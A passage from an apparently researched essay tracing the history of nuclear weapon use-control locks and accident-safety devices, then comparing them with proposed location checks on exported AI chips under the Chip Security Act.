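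The lock was never meant to deal with malfunctions. Blair quoted a 1962 crew manual about a fault that satisfied about half the conditions for launch, so that one more error or malfunction could start a countdown. The crew could prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes by calibrating the missile. After that, Blair wrote, the remaining option was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope that it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened. He also cited a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, more than thirty years after the codes became real. They ranged from mechanical failures to deliberate violations of safety rules.

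### Submarines

The Navy resisted longer, and said openly that its missiles did not need coded locks. John Weinstein, a Navy official, described its safeguards in an article for the Naval Submarine League in the late 1980s. The Navy screened and monitored everyone involved. Different people controlled the keys to the fire-control system, the launcher and the final trigger. A two-person team checked that a launch order was genuine, and the captain and the executive officer each checked it separately. Both officers then had to authorize the launch, and the captain could stop it at any point.

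A rogue captain would therefore have needed many accomplices. But if enough of the crew agreed, or the captain deceived them, they could have fired the weapons without anything from ashore. A coded lock would have required them to get a code from ashore first.

Jerry Miller, who had taken part in a 1961 war game about submarine missiles, objected to such locks because he thought they implied distrust. In a letter to the Naval Submarine League's *Discussions*, written about 1987, he complained that critics invented stories about a captain blowing up the world and gave little credit to "special trust and confidence", a phrase from American officers' commissions. He also feared that locks would make the Trident missile system less reliable, and so less important to deterrence, but he did not estimate the effect and invited younger officers to model it. He acknowledged the Navy's own interest,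 noting that a successful system attracts a larger share of the defence budget.

Holland suspected the critics' motives. He recalled that advocates of land-based missiles had raised the issue first, in the late 1970s, and that academics had followed. Their most eloquent spokesmen, he said, had served in the Air Force, which was true of Blair. He thought some of the critics really wanted nuclear disarmament. He also thought that locks were costly and that using them belittled the selection and training of crews.

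Sending codes to submerged submarines was a more practical difficulty. Bellovin gives a rate of one bit a minute for the extremely low-frequency radio that reaches them. A six-digit code contains about 20 bits and a twelve-digit code about 40, so sending the code alone would take about 20 or 40 minutes. Other radio bands are much faster, but a submarine has to bring an antenna nearer the surface to use them.

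Weinstein's article weakens this objection. He also assured people who doubted that submarines would receive their orders that contact with boats on alert had been "virtually unbroken" for two decades. As with the European locks, a short code can usually be sent with the order to fire. A longer message gives the enemy slightly more to disrupt, and a lock is one more part that can fail, so locks would probably reduce reliability somewhat, but much less than they would if submarines were really out of contact.

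The Navy accepted locks after the Cold War. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to review safeguards against unauthorized and accidental nuclear war. The committee recommended coded devices for missile submarines, according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), which is based on a version with large parts still classified. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force* (1994) extended the aim to all nuclear weapons systems by 1997. The Navy finished its part in 1996 or 1997, after which a launch required a message from outside the submarine.

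The timing fits the view that readiness had been the main obstacle. Kirkpatrick's committee thought the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared, so a possible delay mattered less.

The committee also studied devices that could destroy a missile after launch, when a code can no longer stop it. Such a device could work against both accidental and unauthorized launches. NTI found compelling evidence that the Pentagon adopted the coded locks, but very little public information about what happened to the destruct devices.

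### Offering locks to other countries

A rogue officer in a rival country could start a nuclear war as easily as one at home, so the United States had a reason to share its lock technology with rivals. According to Bellovin, the United States offered it to the Soviet Union in 1971. The Soviets declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people". An army officer, a KGB officer and a political officer shared control of the weapons.

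That explanation comes from a memoir by Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, not from a Soviet document. StrategyPage's *Footballs, Biscuits And Irrational Opponents* (2018) supports part of the story. Without giving sources, it says that the United States offered its locks to other nuclear powers from the beginning, and that France adopted them largely intact. But it also says that the Soviet Union built a greatly modified version from published details. Anatoli Gribkov, a former Soviet general, implied in a 1994 book that Soviet weapons had technical controls at some point. The Soviets could have refused American hardware and developed their own later. The offer is therefore fairly well supported, but the date and the stated reason are less so.

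By the 1990s the United States was more willing to help Russia. Kirkpatrick's committee recommended transferring selected safety, security and control technologies case by case. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (1995) describes talks with Russian leaders about American improvements in use control, held in the hope that Russia would make similar ones. It also offers American support.

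Bellovin says only that China asked for the technology in the 1990s. A short item by Cole (2001) adds that Chinese officials worried after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989 that "military factions" might get control of nuclear weapons. They quietly asked for help, and the United States reportedly refused. Neither account names an official or cites a document, and both may go back to the same source. The Kirkpatrick report's paragraph on reducing nuclear risks with China is entirely classified. The request is plausible, but the reason for the reported refusal is unknown.

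Harold Agnew, who had proposed the NATO lock, complained in his 2005 oral history that lawyers read the Non-Proliferation Treaty as barring such help to India and Pakistan. The treaty recognizes only countries that tested a device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, which excludes both. It forbids those states to help any other country acquire nuclear weapons or "control over such weapons". A lawyer could reasonably worry that those words cover a device meant for control. That clause would not explain a refusal to help China, which tested a bomb in 1964 and joined the treaty in March 1992, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

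Reporting on Pakistan partly confirms Agnew's complaint. In November 2007 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn summarized a New York Times investigation of a secret US programme to protect Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The Bush administration had spent almost $100 million on the programme, which provided training, helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors. The administration debated adding permissive action links but decided that legal restrictions prevented it. The Polish magazine Altair, also drawing on the Times, reports that Washington considered the idea twice, starting in 1998, when Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons. Neither summary mentions the treaty or India, so only Agnew's account supports that part of the complaint.

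The United States could therefore give Pakistan equipment to guard a warhead, but not a lock to put inside it. Describing locks as tools of national control probably made them harder to share. When Kirkpatrick's committee recommended transfers to other countries, it justified them as a way to reduce the risk of "inadvertent or accidental nuclear detonation". The memo that had persuaded Kennedy did not mention that purpose.

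Other reasons to hesitate were unrelated to labels. Details of a lock might reveal something about the weapon around it. Pakistan might also have used locks to justify keeping assembled weapons with troops in the field, as NATO had, even though a partly dismantled warhead may be harder to misuse than a complete one with a lock. Altair cites American experts who believed that Pakistan took some warheads apart in 2001 and divided its arsenal among six guarded bases.

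Pakistan had its own doubts about American help. Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) mentions Pakistan's reluctance to reveal critical details of its arsenal. According to Dawn, Pakistani officials suspected that American technology in their warheads might include a secret "kill switch". To accept an American lock, they would have had to believe that only Pakistan would hold the key.

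## Devices that prevent nuclear accidents, 1959 to 1990

While Sandia was building coded locks, its engineers were also fitting nuclear weapons with devices that reduced the chance that a bomb would detonate if its aircraft crashed or someone mishandled it. Unlike the locks, these devices did not restrict who could use the bomb, so their history gives a rough test of whether agencies pay more readily for control than for safety.

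### Switches that sense a launch

A design change made nuclear weapons accidents more dangerous in the late 1950s. Crews had kept the nuclear core of earlier bombs apart from the explosives until shortly before use, so a crash could not normally cause a nuclear explosion. From 1957 the United States deployed "sealed-pit" weapons, which were easier to maintain and quicker to use because they left the factory with the nuclear material already in place. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* explains that switches and other components then had to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion by keeping electrical energy away from the detonators.

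In January 1958 an Air Force safety group reviewed the Mk 49 warhead. Stevens, then a young project engineer, told the group that the warhead was inert until it received two separate 28-volt signals in flight. The group's report still warned that anyone with some equipment, a little time and knowledge of the circuits could detonate it, and that guards were the main protection. Robert Peurifoy, Stevens's supervisor, was unwilling to rely on guards, so he had Stevens add the pair of acceleration-sensing switches later used in the Jupiter's warhead.

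Engineers came to call these switches environmental sensing devices. Although the group had warned about sabotage, Stevens recalls that the switches were meant to guard against mistakes by friendly troops. The director of the Livermore laboratory had seen a technician at a military site testing a warhead's connector with a volt-ohm meter, apparently without permission.

The Army objected to Sandia's switches. An Army arsenal made the equipment that armed the Jupiter missile's warhead during re-entry, and an Army captain argued that the switches might interfere at that moment. Sandia turned them around so that they would respond to the launch instead. The Army never accepted that the switches were needed, but the Air Force group endorsed them and they were installed.

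In May 1959 Stevens became coordinator of a multimillion-dollar programme to put such devices into all nuclear warheads bound for Europe. Sandia added them to weapons still in design or production, and supplied kits that military crews could install in the rest. To save money, it took the risk of relying on one type of switch for most of the stockpile. The switch was so small that the diameter of its piston had to be accurate to 20 millionths of an inch, and the effort to make it led Willis Whitfield, a Sandia engineer, to invent the clean room.

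Donald Cotter, who would soon help demonstrate the PAL in Washington, championed the programme. Sandia's sales pitch was clumsy, and officers could take offence at a safety device as well as at a lock. Staff called the switches "goofproofers", and someone in the Air Force told a Sandia manager that the service had no "goof off" personnel. Some of Sandia's own weapon designers resented the order to add the switches and found it awkward to explain to their military contacts why a safety change was necessary.

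### The Goldsboro crash

Motion sensors protect bombs less well than missiles because a bomb experiences essentially the same environment whether it falls by accident or on purpose (Donnell, *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, 2011).

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed, and the aircraft broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Five of the eight crew survived. Two 4-megaton Mk 39 hydrogen bombs fell out. The National Security Archive (2022) has published Sandia's reports from February 1961, which trace what happened to each bomb.

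The break-up pulled out the lanyards that connected the bombs to the aircraft, as a deliberate release would have. One bomb's parachute opened, and several devices came on, including its thermal battery. The bomb went through its normal arming sequence as it fell and landed essentially intact. It did not detonate because its arm/safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was set to safe. The other bomb's parachute did not open, so its arming sequence did not get as far. It broke apart when it hit the ground.

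Weaver counts four safety mechanisms on the first bomb, and the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of them. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, wrote in 1969 that the fourth, a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch", had stood between the country and a catastrophe. The switch was a weak safeguard because many such switches had a small motor that turned them when it received 28 volts from the aircraft, and a loose wire could supply that voltage by accident. Jones noted that bombs had flown with the switch on "arm" because of short circuits or human error.

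According to Stevens, Sandia had already designed a modification kit that would have made the bomb respond better to such a crash, but the Air Force had not yet installed it. After the accident, bombs of this type went into storage until they had the kit. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking that such kits were installed promptly.

A coded lock might have helped at Goldsboro, although it would have been a poor substitute for a safety device. The Mk 39 had no such lock in 1961, and Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons for NATO, not those on bombers patrolling from American bases. If the bomb had carried a PAL, and the code had stayed on the ground until the order for war, the lock would have acted as a second open switch. A stray voltage that could turn a motor would have been unlikely to reproduce a coded series of pulses.

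But engineers designed the lock to stop people, not to survive a crash. If the wreckage had crushed the wiring, current might have bypassed the lock as easily as any other open switch. The lock also would not have protected the conventional explosives, which went off in two of four bombs and scattered radioactive material when another B-52 crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966. And a lock protects a bomb only until the code arrives. If a bomber had broken up over North Carolina on its way to an authorized attack, preventing a nuclear detonation would again have depended on the arm/safe switch, which the crew might already have moved.

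### Strong links, weak links and a unique signal

Designers had been relying on untested assumptions about how weapons would behave in a crash. According to Donnell, they assumed, for example, that soldered joints would come apart and that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. In the late 1960s Sandia formed a safety department, which tested components in fires and other harsh conditions. Circuit boards melted and made new connections. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and an impact or a stray signal could force a switch shut.

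In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, set limits on the chance of a premature nuclear detonation. Before a bomb received its pre-arming signal, the chance could be at most one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in any single accident. Nobody could show by testing that a weapon met these limits, because too few weapons had been in accidents and possible accidents were too varied. The Pentagon therefore looked for a design that would behave predictably even in an accident nobody had predicted.

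The result was enhanced nuclear detonation safety, which works as follows:

1. A strong metal barrier surrounds the parts needed for a nuclear detonation, such as the detonators and the electrical unit that fires them. It keeps out stray electricity, including lightning.
2. Arming signals can pass through the barrier only at a strong link, a tough mechanical switch that is normally open and is designed to stay open if damaged.
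3. The strong link closes only when it receives a "unique signal", a complex pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. The weapon does not store the pattern, so it has to come from the aircraft or missile when the crew arms the weapon. If the strong link receives a wrong pattern, it locks itself open for good.
4. A long enough fire will eventually destroy any barrier. One of the essential parts inside is therefore a weak link, designed to fail first. It may contain a material that melts well below the temperature at which the barrier or the strong link would give way.

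In a fuel fire, the barrier and strong link keep electricity out while the weak link heats up and fails. If the barrier fails later, current can reach the firing parts, but they no longer work. At Goldsboro, a bomb with this system would still have lost its lanyards and opened its parachute, but the strong link would have stayed open because nobody had sent the unique signal.

The unique signal returned Donald Wilkes's coded switch to its original purpose of safety, and nobody has to keep the pattern secret.

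Designers combine several such safety subsystems to meet the limit of one in a million. If two subsystems each fail in one accident in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in one accident in a million. This calculation depends heavily on independence. If a tenth of the first subsystem's failures came from a kind of damage that also destroys the second, both would fail in about one accident in 10,000, a hundred times the limit.

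### Why Sandia kept locks and safety devices separate

Stevens writes that Sandia always refused to use one switch as both a PAL and a strong link. Both are normally open switches in the arming circuit, but they need to close at different times, so Sandia gave them separate hardware and even separate research departments.

A use-control switch should close soon after the crew receives a valid order, so that the weapon is ready, but a safety switch should close as late as possible, ideally after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target. In between, the aircraft may have to taxi, take off and fly for hours with an authorized weapon on board, and it can crash at any point. If a single switch served both purposes and closed at authorization, it would give no protection during that time. If it closed only at release, the crew would need to receive the code in flight, and a failed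 radio link could leave them with a useless bomb.

The B61-5 bomb tested this principle in the late 1970s. It was the first weapon with most of the latest improvements in safety, security and use control. But NATO alert forces were to carry it on the F-4, an old fighter-bomber that had no equipment to send the unique signal in flight. The Air Force had foreseen this and required a switch on the outside of the bomb that bypassed one of its two safety components. Under the Air Force's proposed rules, ground crews would set the bypass when they loaded the bomb and leave it set while the aircraft was on alert.

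Sandia objected in December 1977. The bypassed component was meant to protect the bomb from stray voltages in the aircraft, and F-4s had produced at least five such faults in four years, one of which had operated a safety component in a bomb. Stevens proposed that the ground crew instead send the unique signal when they entered the PAL code, which he understood to be the latest practical time.

Leon Smith, who had once carried the PAL demonstration kit to Washington, represented Sandia in a review at an air base in West Germany. The review recommended approving the Air Force's rules. Smith disagreed with the timing of the bypass, concluding that crews could set it at the last opportunity before take-off and still be ready in time. Sandia did not take the dispute higher, and Stevens was certain that one reason was the F-4's approaching retirement from the mission. The alert bombs therefore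 waited on the runway with a main safety device already bypassed, though no one could unlock them without the code.

### The Fowler letter

Older bombs lacked the new safety system. By the end of 1973 Peurifoy, newly in charge of weapon development at Sandia, had concluded that the bombs and missiles carried by alert aircraft were a high risk. He proposed refitting the older bombs.

Sandia's own managers were the first to oppose the refit. At a meeting in February 1974, two vice presidents argued that it would suggest Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. General Ernest Graves, who ran the military side of the Atomic Energy Commission, heard the proposal in April and took no action.

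Glenn Fowler, Peurifoy's boss, put the warning in a letter dated 15 November 1974. He proposed a ten-year joint programme with the Defense Department to retire or refit seven types of air-delivered weapon and replace four others with new models. As interim measures, Sandia recommended telling the secretary of defense about the risk and limiting alerts to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

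The letter went to Graves but also reached Cotter, who had left Sandia and now chaired the Military Liaison Committee, the Pentagon's link with the weapon builders. Both men visited Sandia, where Stan Spray, a safety engineer, showed them scorched and crushed weapon parts. His presentation became known as the "Burned-Board" briefing. Stevens writes that the two men reportedly became so angry that "their comments defied reason".

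The National Security Archive attributes the anger to a perceived challenge to how officials were managing the stockpile. That explanation fits Cotter better than indifference to safety does, since he had championed the sensing devices in 1959. In 1974 he held one of the offices responsible for the weapons Sandia was calling unsafe. Jack Howard, who had championed the same devices at Sandia's Livermore branch, was Sandia's executive vice president by then and apparently stayed passive when the managers rejected Peurifoy's proposal.

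In 1979 the Defense Department responded by accepting the goal of a safer stockpile, but it preferred replacing weapons to refitting them. It agreed to two refit programmes, asked for further study of ten weapon systems and left out 17. Morgan Sparks, Sandia's president, told a House committee in 1980 that the budget did not include the requested money. In the end there were only three refit programmes, though early retirements and changes in deployment achieved some of the other aims.

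Replacement was also slow. In December 1977 the Energy Department, which had inherited the weapons laboratories, cancelled a new bomb with the modern safety system, the B77, because it cost too much. Livermore blamed the safety system for the cost, but later reviews attributed it to the number of new technologies in the bomb. By 1990 only half the weapons in the stockpile had enhanced nuclear detonation safety, according to Weaver, who cites a report to Congress that year by a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell.

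### The W69 missile

The longest dispute was over the W69, the warhead of a short-range missile carried by B-52s. In February 1988 Peurifoy invited the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the Defense and Energy departments, to a briefing on older weapons, but got no reply. That July an Energy Department review under Gordon Moe, a defense contractor, warned that the chance of an accident would remain "unacceptably high" until someone resolved the open issues. In early 1989 Sandia's president softened a letter of concern and sent it to a lower-ranking official than his staff had suggested, to protect their working relationship, but the official did not answer.

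Stevens, who admits his account is opinionated, thinks luck broke the deadlock. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn was in New Mexico campaigning for a colleague and stopped at Sandia, where he heard Peurifoy's briefing. Glenn asked whether James Watkins, the new secretary of energy, knew about the problem, and promised to raise it with him. Moe was then hired to brief Watkins and Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense.

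In May 1990 the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had decided to keep the missile on alert. Cheney ordered it off the alert bombers in June, pending a safety study. A joint study in July found the missile's safety inadequate, and in December, sixteen years after Fowler's letter, Cheney permanently banned loading it on alert bombers in peacetime.

### Did safety lag because it controlled nobody?

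Some evidence suggests that officials supported control more than safety. Donnell writes that most of the early changes to sealed-pit weapons were meant to prevent deliberate unauthorized use. Around 1970 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, reviewed old presidential directives, renewing Kennedy's order on PALs and rescinding two directives on safety. A new directive soon replaced one. The other, which had given the Atomic Energy Commission a role in safety decisions, was not replaced for 13 years, and then only by an agreement between departments.

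The sensing devices are a counterexample. The programme to equip warheads for Europe with them took about two years and was under way before Harold Agnew proposed a lock to Congress. But the programme did not arise only from concern about accidents. The Air Force group had been worried about sabotage, and Sandia's first major safety report, completed in 1959, listed the devices among protections against deliberate acts.

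A less ambiguous case came in 1962, when engineers found that radio or radar emissions could set off a small explosive-driven switch that served as a main safety device in the B27 bomb. The bombs went into safe storage at once, and engineers designed a replacement switch that emissions could not affect. This was purely an accident risk, with no enemy or disloyal ally involved. Locks that restrained American crews, such as those on Minuteman missiles and submarines, could take decades to be introduced.

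Lack of knowledge explains much of the delay before 1968. In Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), the laboratories judged that an accident's heat or shock had a relatively small, though never negligible, chance of setting off a weapon. They gave special attention to deliberate misuse instead. Stevens thinks weapon designers did not fully appreciate the danger of accidents for another six years.

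Progress after that was slow, and the best explanation is the cost of refitting old weapons. A sensing device was a single switch that soldiers could install from a kit. The new safety system needed a barrier around the firing parts and equipment on the delivery aircraft to send the signal. By about 1972, only a few years after the research began, the system was standard for new designs. The government was therefore willing to buy safety in a new weapon but much less willing to rebuild an old one that it expected to retire.

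Cheney's remedy for the W69 was simply to stop loading it, so money does not explain that case. The remedy reduced readiness, which mattered less as the Cold War ended. Sandia had argued in a 1961 report that better safety could sometimes improve readiness by making it acceptable to keep weapons on higher alert. That argument did not help in 1974, when Sandia was asking the Air Force to take existing weapons off alert.

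Divided responsibility made the delay worse. Sandia could identify a dangerous bomb, but only the Defense Department could take it off an aircraft. Stevens notes that defence officials and officers usually held their posts only briefly, while the engineers stayed for decades. In 1977 Cotter, trying to save money, cut his committee's nuclear safety staff from three officers to one.

The PAL also had a president's support, which the Fowler letter lacked, but this explanation is hard to separate from the appeal of control. Kennedy backed the lock because American custody of weapons in allied hands had become a political problem. Faulty wiring in American bombs caused no comparable dispute with Congress or the allies. Safety improvements may have lacked a powerful sponsor partly because they offered no control over anyone else.

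Presenting the safety system as a form of control might have got it considered earlier, but would not necessarily have kept it in use. The B61-5 had both a lock and a safety device called a strong link, and the Air Force was willing to leave the lock in place throughout an alert while bypassing the strong link.

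## Location checks on exported AI chips

The United States has barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore can ship them on. No American personnel stay with the chips that American companies sell abroad, as soldiers did with the nuclear weapons the United States sent to Europe. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that the Bureau of Industry and Security has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export. The Chip Security Act is meant to give the bureau a reliable way to find out.

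### The bill and its deadlines

Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Intelligence Committee, introduced the bill in May 2025. The sponsors of the House version included Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Senate bill required "chip security mechanisms" on high-performance AI chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification.

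Foster had originally planned a stronger bill. Reuters reported in 2025 that he was preparing it to track chips and also to stop unlicensed ones from booting up. The Chip Security Act does not include the boot restriction, so a chip that fails the location check keeps working.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. It allows several methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) groups them as inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, and location signals from the chip. The Commerce Department would choose among them, and one would be enough. The mechanism would have to verify "to the maximum extent practicable" whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect.

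The revision also gave everyone more time, as Rehman found by comparing the two versions.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Reporting of failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Government assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
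| Stronger mechanisms, if the assessment favours them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within two years of the assessment |

If Congress enacts the bill in December 2026, the first checks could start as late as December 2027 and the stronger mechanisms as late as December 2030. Rehman wants the bill passed because of the risk of human extinction from AI, but suspects that the chip industry obtained the delays and fears that some of the deadlines will come too late. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without saying that they must be unannounced, so a dishonest data centre could prepare for them.

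By then a scandal had given the bill momentum. On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that allegedly diverted Nvidia chips to China. The committee's chair, Tim Scott, said in his opening remarks that if advanced chips were going to China, "That door must be locked. The key must be thrown away" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Act would come closer to monitoring where chips go than to blocking them.

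The Act had not passed Congress by 5 December, but its prospects were good. Newsroom America describes it as one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) wrote that Congress was likely to pass three measures strengthening export controls by the end of the year.

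### How a timed signal locates a chip

Satellite navigation is a poor way to track AI chips. Transformer points out that GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and that they are easy to fake. Most technical proposals instead time a signal, or "ping", between the chip and a server whose location is known. The check works as follows:

1. Each chip contains its own secret signing key, and a register records which key belongs to which chip and where that chip should be.
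2. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the result.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which only that key could have produced.
5. The server multiplies half the elapsed time by the speed of light. The chip cannot be farther away than the result.

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum. If a chip's reply reaches a server 4 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the signal had at most 2 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which reduces the limit to about 400 kilometres, but only if the signal travelled through fibre the whole way. A smuggler could use a microwave radio link, which is nearly as fast as light in a vacuum, so a regulator who wants proof should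 use the 600-kilometre limit.

Ordinary delays make the chip seem farther away than it is. The chip takes time to sign its reply, routers hold data in queues, and cables rarely run straight. Each millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometres to the maximum distance calculated from the speed of light in a vacuum. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove that anyone moved the chip, although a quick one does prove that it is near.

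How much delay the check can tolerate depends on geography. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 1,900 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a server there can rule out that a chip is in China if the reply arrives within about 12 milliseconds. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need the reply within about one millisecond, and a chip that is where it should be might fail on a congested network. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the method as much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export controls. That seems right for Malaysia but doubtful for northern Vietnam.

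A smuggler might try to fool the server with a relay, such as a small computer in Kuala Lumpur that answers for a chip in Shenzhen. The computer does not have the key, so it has to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. The round trip of about 5,000 kilometres takes at least 17 milliseconds, and the server detects the delay. The number has to be random because otherwise the smuggler could have the chip sign answers in advance and store them in Kuala Lumpur.

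Tampering is more dangerous because the server locates the key, which may no longer be in the chip. Someone who extracts the key can put it in the computer in Kuala Lumpur, and the chip in Shenzhen will pass every check. But each chip has a different key, so a smuggler has to break into every chip, and may ruin some of them. Bribing whoever runs the trusted server might also work.

Disconnecting the chip and letting it miss its checks is much easier. The bureau would then know that the chip had stopped responding, but not where it was. Chips in legitimate use also stop responding during repairs or network failures, and the House text allows a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism before anyone has to report a problem.

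An invented example shows why the pattern of failures matters. Suppose an exporter has 100,000 chips abroad and 2% of them miss a check in an ordinary week. That is 2,000 chips, close to the 2,400 in the Malaysian smuggling case that CNAS recounts. The smuggled chips would stand out because they all disappeared from one building and kept missing checks. A smuggler who removed a few dozen a week from several sites would be harder to notice.

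The equipment is cheap by the standards of the chip trade. Transformer cites estimates that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5–12.5 million a year. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used servers rented from Google, which suggests that some of the new servers may be unnecessary.

### Georgetown's assessment

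The most thorough public evaluation is *Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise explained the findings in an interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

Tavenner gives one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The number is very uncertain because researchers have to guess how much smuggling remains hidden. The more than ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered set only a minimum. Feldgoise compared smuggling to an iceberg that might be 50% or 90% under water, which means the true total could be two or ten times what investigators have found.

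The CSET team compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation. It judged them on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and geolocation by timed pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. The team recommended that the bureau initially accept any method that met all four. This standard appears stricter than the House bill, which would let Commerce accept a company's attestation.

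The team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. An inspector has to travel to each site and can be misled, as happened in Malaysia, while a server can repeat a ping every day for almost nothing. The team still recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results, because someone has to visit the building to find out why a chip has stopped answering pings.

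The simulations compare ways of detecting diversion but don't show how much detection would improve security. Feldgoise said that pings have "serious limitations". Pings would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, which could deter some of them, but he considered the size of that effect unknowable. The bureau is also short of the staff it would need to pursue the leads.

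### More exports or fewer customers

Supporters present location checks as a way to sell more chips as well as to catch smugglers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without them, the bureau has to choose between broad restrictions, which push foreign buyers towards Chinese chips, and looser ones, which make smuggling easier. With location checks, American companies could export more and the bureau could concentrate on suspicious cases. General Stevenson made a similar argument for locks in Europe.

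The government has since moved towards broad restrictions. On 16 November 2026 it began requiring licences for AI chip exports to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, according to McGuire. Reliable location data would give officials a reason to grant those licences more freely. But that is a political decision, and a committee chair who takes a hard line may not be looking for reasons to export more.

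The chip industry made nearly the opposite prediction. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the tracking requirements were "burdensome". They asked for a full review of technical feasibility first, and warned that the requirements could cost too much without achieving their goals. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

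Nvidia, a member of the association, was reportedly less doubtful in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" when he discussed the technical details with them. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes the article, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so his account would be weak evidence on its own.

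Nvidia's conduct supports him. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers to monitor their chips across data centres, though it would not tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. It said customers could use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for the bureau's audits. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses server data and signal delays, much as the advocates had proposed.

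Huang's public position had changed too. Fortune reported that in 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and noted that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack. At the hearing, he said he had probably become aware around 2025 that smuggling was possible. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he presented Fleet Intelligence as technology to help detect and prevent smuggling, and said that no company could stop it alone.

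Location checks therefore seem feasible. It is less clear whether they would work with a dishonest customer, since the companies most likely to smuggle chips would be installing and running the tool. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, while smugglers may have moved more than four times that number into China in two years.

The industry's concern about foreign trust is more persuasive. Buyers in countries that have done nothing wrong would have to accept a device that reports to an American company and possibly to the American government. They might prefer a Chinese supplier, although Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei, the main alternative, was still far behind in quality and scale.

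### China's complaint about backdoors

China objected while the bill was still in committee. In the summer of 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to meet American limits on sales to China. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips have location tracking and "can remotely shut down the technology", according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025).

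Nvidia replied that its chips contain no "kill switches" or backdoors, and argued that both would be bad ideas. It had already said that its chips could gather the data needed to check their location. Transformer noted that timed location checks need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and that the bill requires neither.

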